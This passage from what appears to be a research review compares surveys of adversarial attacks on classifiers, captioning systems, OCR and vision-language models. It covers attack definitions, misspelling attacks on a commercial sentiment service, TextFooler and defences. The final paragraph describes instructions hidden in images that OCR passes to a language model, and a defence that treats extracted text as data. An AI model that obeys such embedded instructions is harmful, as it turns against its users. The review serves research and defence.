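The surveys also define an attack differently. Jain and colleagues use the familiar perturbation budget, with a separate limit for each kind of input. Akhtar and colleagues give a definition of this kind too, but add a broader one for attacks it leaves out. If $M$ is the model, $\ell$ the correct output and $S_I$ the set of images that people would accept as showing $\ell$, an adversarial image $\tilde I$ satisfies

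$$M(\tilde I) \neq \ell \quad \text{and} \quad \tilde I \in S_I.$$

This definition covers visible stickers and watermarks. WASP seems to meet it, because volunteers found almost all the altered pages readable. The drawback is that nobody can compute $S_I$, so researchers have to ask people, and many of the image studies did not do this.

The term "target image" can mislead readers who go from a survey to the papers. Akhtar and colleagues use it for the clean picture that the attacker alters, while in M-Attack and similar work it means a second picture that the attacker wants the model to describe.

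### Does the language model make an attack harder?

Akhtar and colleagues (2021) write that a captioning system is harder to attack than an image classifier because each word of a caption depends on the others. Jain and colleagues write that joining an encoder to open-ended text generation amplifies the effect of a small perturbation. The experiments support each claim for a different attack goal, although the two seem to conflict.

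An attacker who wants a particular output has to control how the language stage uses the image, which is why Chen and colleagues rarely got a matching caption by attacking the encoder as a classifier. An attacker who only wants a wrong output can ignore the language stage, as Mei and colleagues did and as WASP does. So the language model can make it harder to choose the output, but it does little to prevent a wrong one once the image encoder has failed.

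### Whether attacks on text were "impractical"

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues use the word "impractical" for the first method of computing adversarial images, which they considered too computationally demanding, and for adversarial texts that researchers write by hand. They do not apply it to attacks on text in general. They expected further work to overcome the need for manual effort, and they describe black-box attacks as more practical than white-box ones.

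They come close to such a verdict when they discuss whether people notice the changes. They argue that misspellings and grammatical errors are unlikely to work against a real system because a person or a grammar checker can easily spot them, and they accept such examples only for making models more robust. Yet their survey reprints a film review in which a few misspellings, including "terrib1e", changed the rating given by Amazon's commercial sentiment service from 100% negative to 89% positive. In the same year, Wang and colleagues wrote that adversarial texts could effectively evade text analysers and might help to spread disinformation.

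Zhang and colleagues were right that an attack on text can change its meaning, and later studies of TextFooler showed how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that an attack fails if people can see the change, which is wrong because often only the classifier reads the text. Their doubt about typos has become more justified, as misspellings now have much less effect on large language models.

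Kapoor and colleagues (2025) describe TextFooler as replacing words with similar ones and achieving high success rates, but they omit the human studies from 2020 and 2021 that cast doubt on those rates.

The surveys also differ in how hopeful they are about defences. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, recent defences have substantially improved the robustness of existing models. Li and colleagues' comparison of defences for BERT only partly supports this, since even with the best defence, BERT misclassified nearly half the news stories when attacked with TextFooler. Jain and colleagues are more cautious about images, and warn that cleaning the input usually gives only partial protection against an attacker who knows it is being cleaned.

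### The forecast that captioning attacks would grow

Akhtar and colleagues found few attacks on captioning by 2021, but expected "a gradual rise in the popularity of captioning attack". They name three attacks, one of which treats every sentence as a single label, an approach that Chen and colleagues had considered and rejected.

This was a safe prediction. They had counted over 3,000 new papers on attacks and defences in about three years, so almost any topic in the field was likely to grow. They attached no number or date to the prediction, and they predicted even more interest in attacks on object detectors.

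New attacks on captioners did follow, including AICAttack in 2024, VEAttack in 2025 and CaptionFool in 2026. These few examples don't establish a trend, and nobody seems to have counted such attacks by year. The forecast looks much more accurate if it includes attacks on general vision-language models. M-Attack and O-Attack both measure success by asking a commercial model to describe a picture, which is effectively captioning. But captioning has become less visible as a separate topic. Jain and colleagues have no heading for it and mention it mainly as a task for testing attacks.

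### Was the 2025 survey the first comprehensive one?

Other surveys had covered attacks on multimodal systems before Kapoor and colleagues published what is, to the best of their knowledge, the first comprehensive summary of threats to these systems. Zhang and colleagues included a section on attacks across modalities in 2019, and Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of attacks on large vision-language models. Kapoor and colleagues may still have been the first to treat text, images, audio and video together at length.

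The word "comprehensive" is harder to defend, because their matrix cites only three works on optimised image changes that affect a model's text. These do not include Show-and-Fool, the attack on Tesseract or the early attacks on visual question answering, all of which Zhang and colleagues had described six years earlier. An engineer who relied on the matrix would learn that images can carry harmful instructions, but not that altering the image of a page can make software misread a date or a sum.

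### The gaps the surveys name, and how little they say about OCR

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues listed several open problems. Text attacks were much less effective on models other than the ones they were designed for, many required manual work, and nobody had attacked generative text models or examined the attention mechanism. Researchers have since worked on all of these problems. Language models now generate adversarial texts automatically, and a 2025 attack directly targets the attention mechanism in image encoders.

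Jain and colleagues say that evaluation is still fragmented, especially outside vision-language models. They also note that audio and video are less studied than images, and that defences often suit only one kind of attack. Of the 65 works in their table, 58 use images or video, and only 4 specifically target video.

The same table shows how serious the first problem is. The results column mixes attack success rates with falls in accuracy, similarity scores and remarks such as "Consistently high". One entry is just "86%", with no indication of what it measures. Many others give the highest rate a study reached, which may not be typical. For an attack on four commercial systems, the table lists every rate, from 22% on Google's Bard to 86% on Baidu's ERNIE. If it had listed only the highest, the attack would have looked almost four times as effective as it was on Bard. This problem is not new.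 Zhang and colleagues left the performance measures for individual tasks out of their earlier survey.

The surveys hardly mention OCR. Zhang and colleagues describe one attack on Tesseract and one on scene text. Akhtar and colleagues mention a scene-text attack in connection with captioning. Their chapter on tasks beyond classification has no heading for OCR or visual question answering, although Chen and Xu's watermark attack on OCR had appeared the year before. Attacks on document parsers and their layout stage appeared too late for either survey to include.

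Jain and colleagues discuss OCR as the channel through which an attacker's words reach the language model. The danger they describe arises when OCR reads those words correctly. One remedy they review is to separate the user's instructions from text extracted from an image, so that the model treats the extracted text only as data. This could stop the model from following an instruction in the image to ignore the question, but it would not help when OCR misreads a word.
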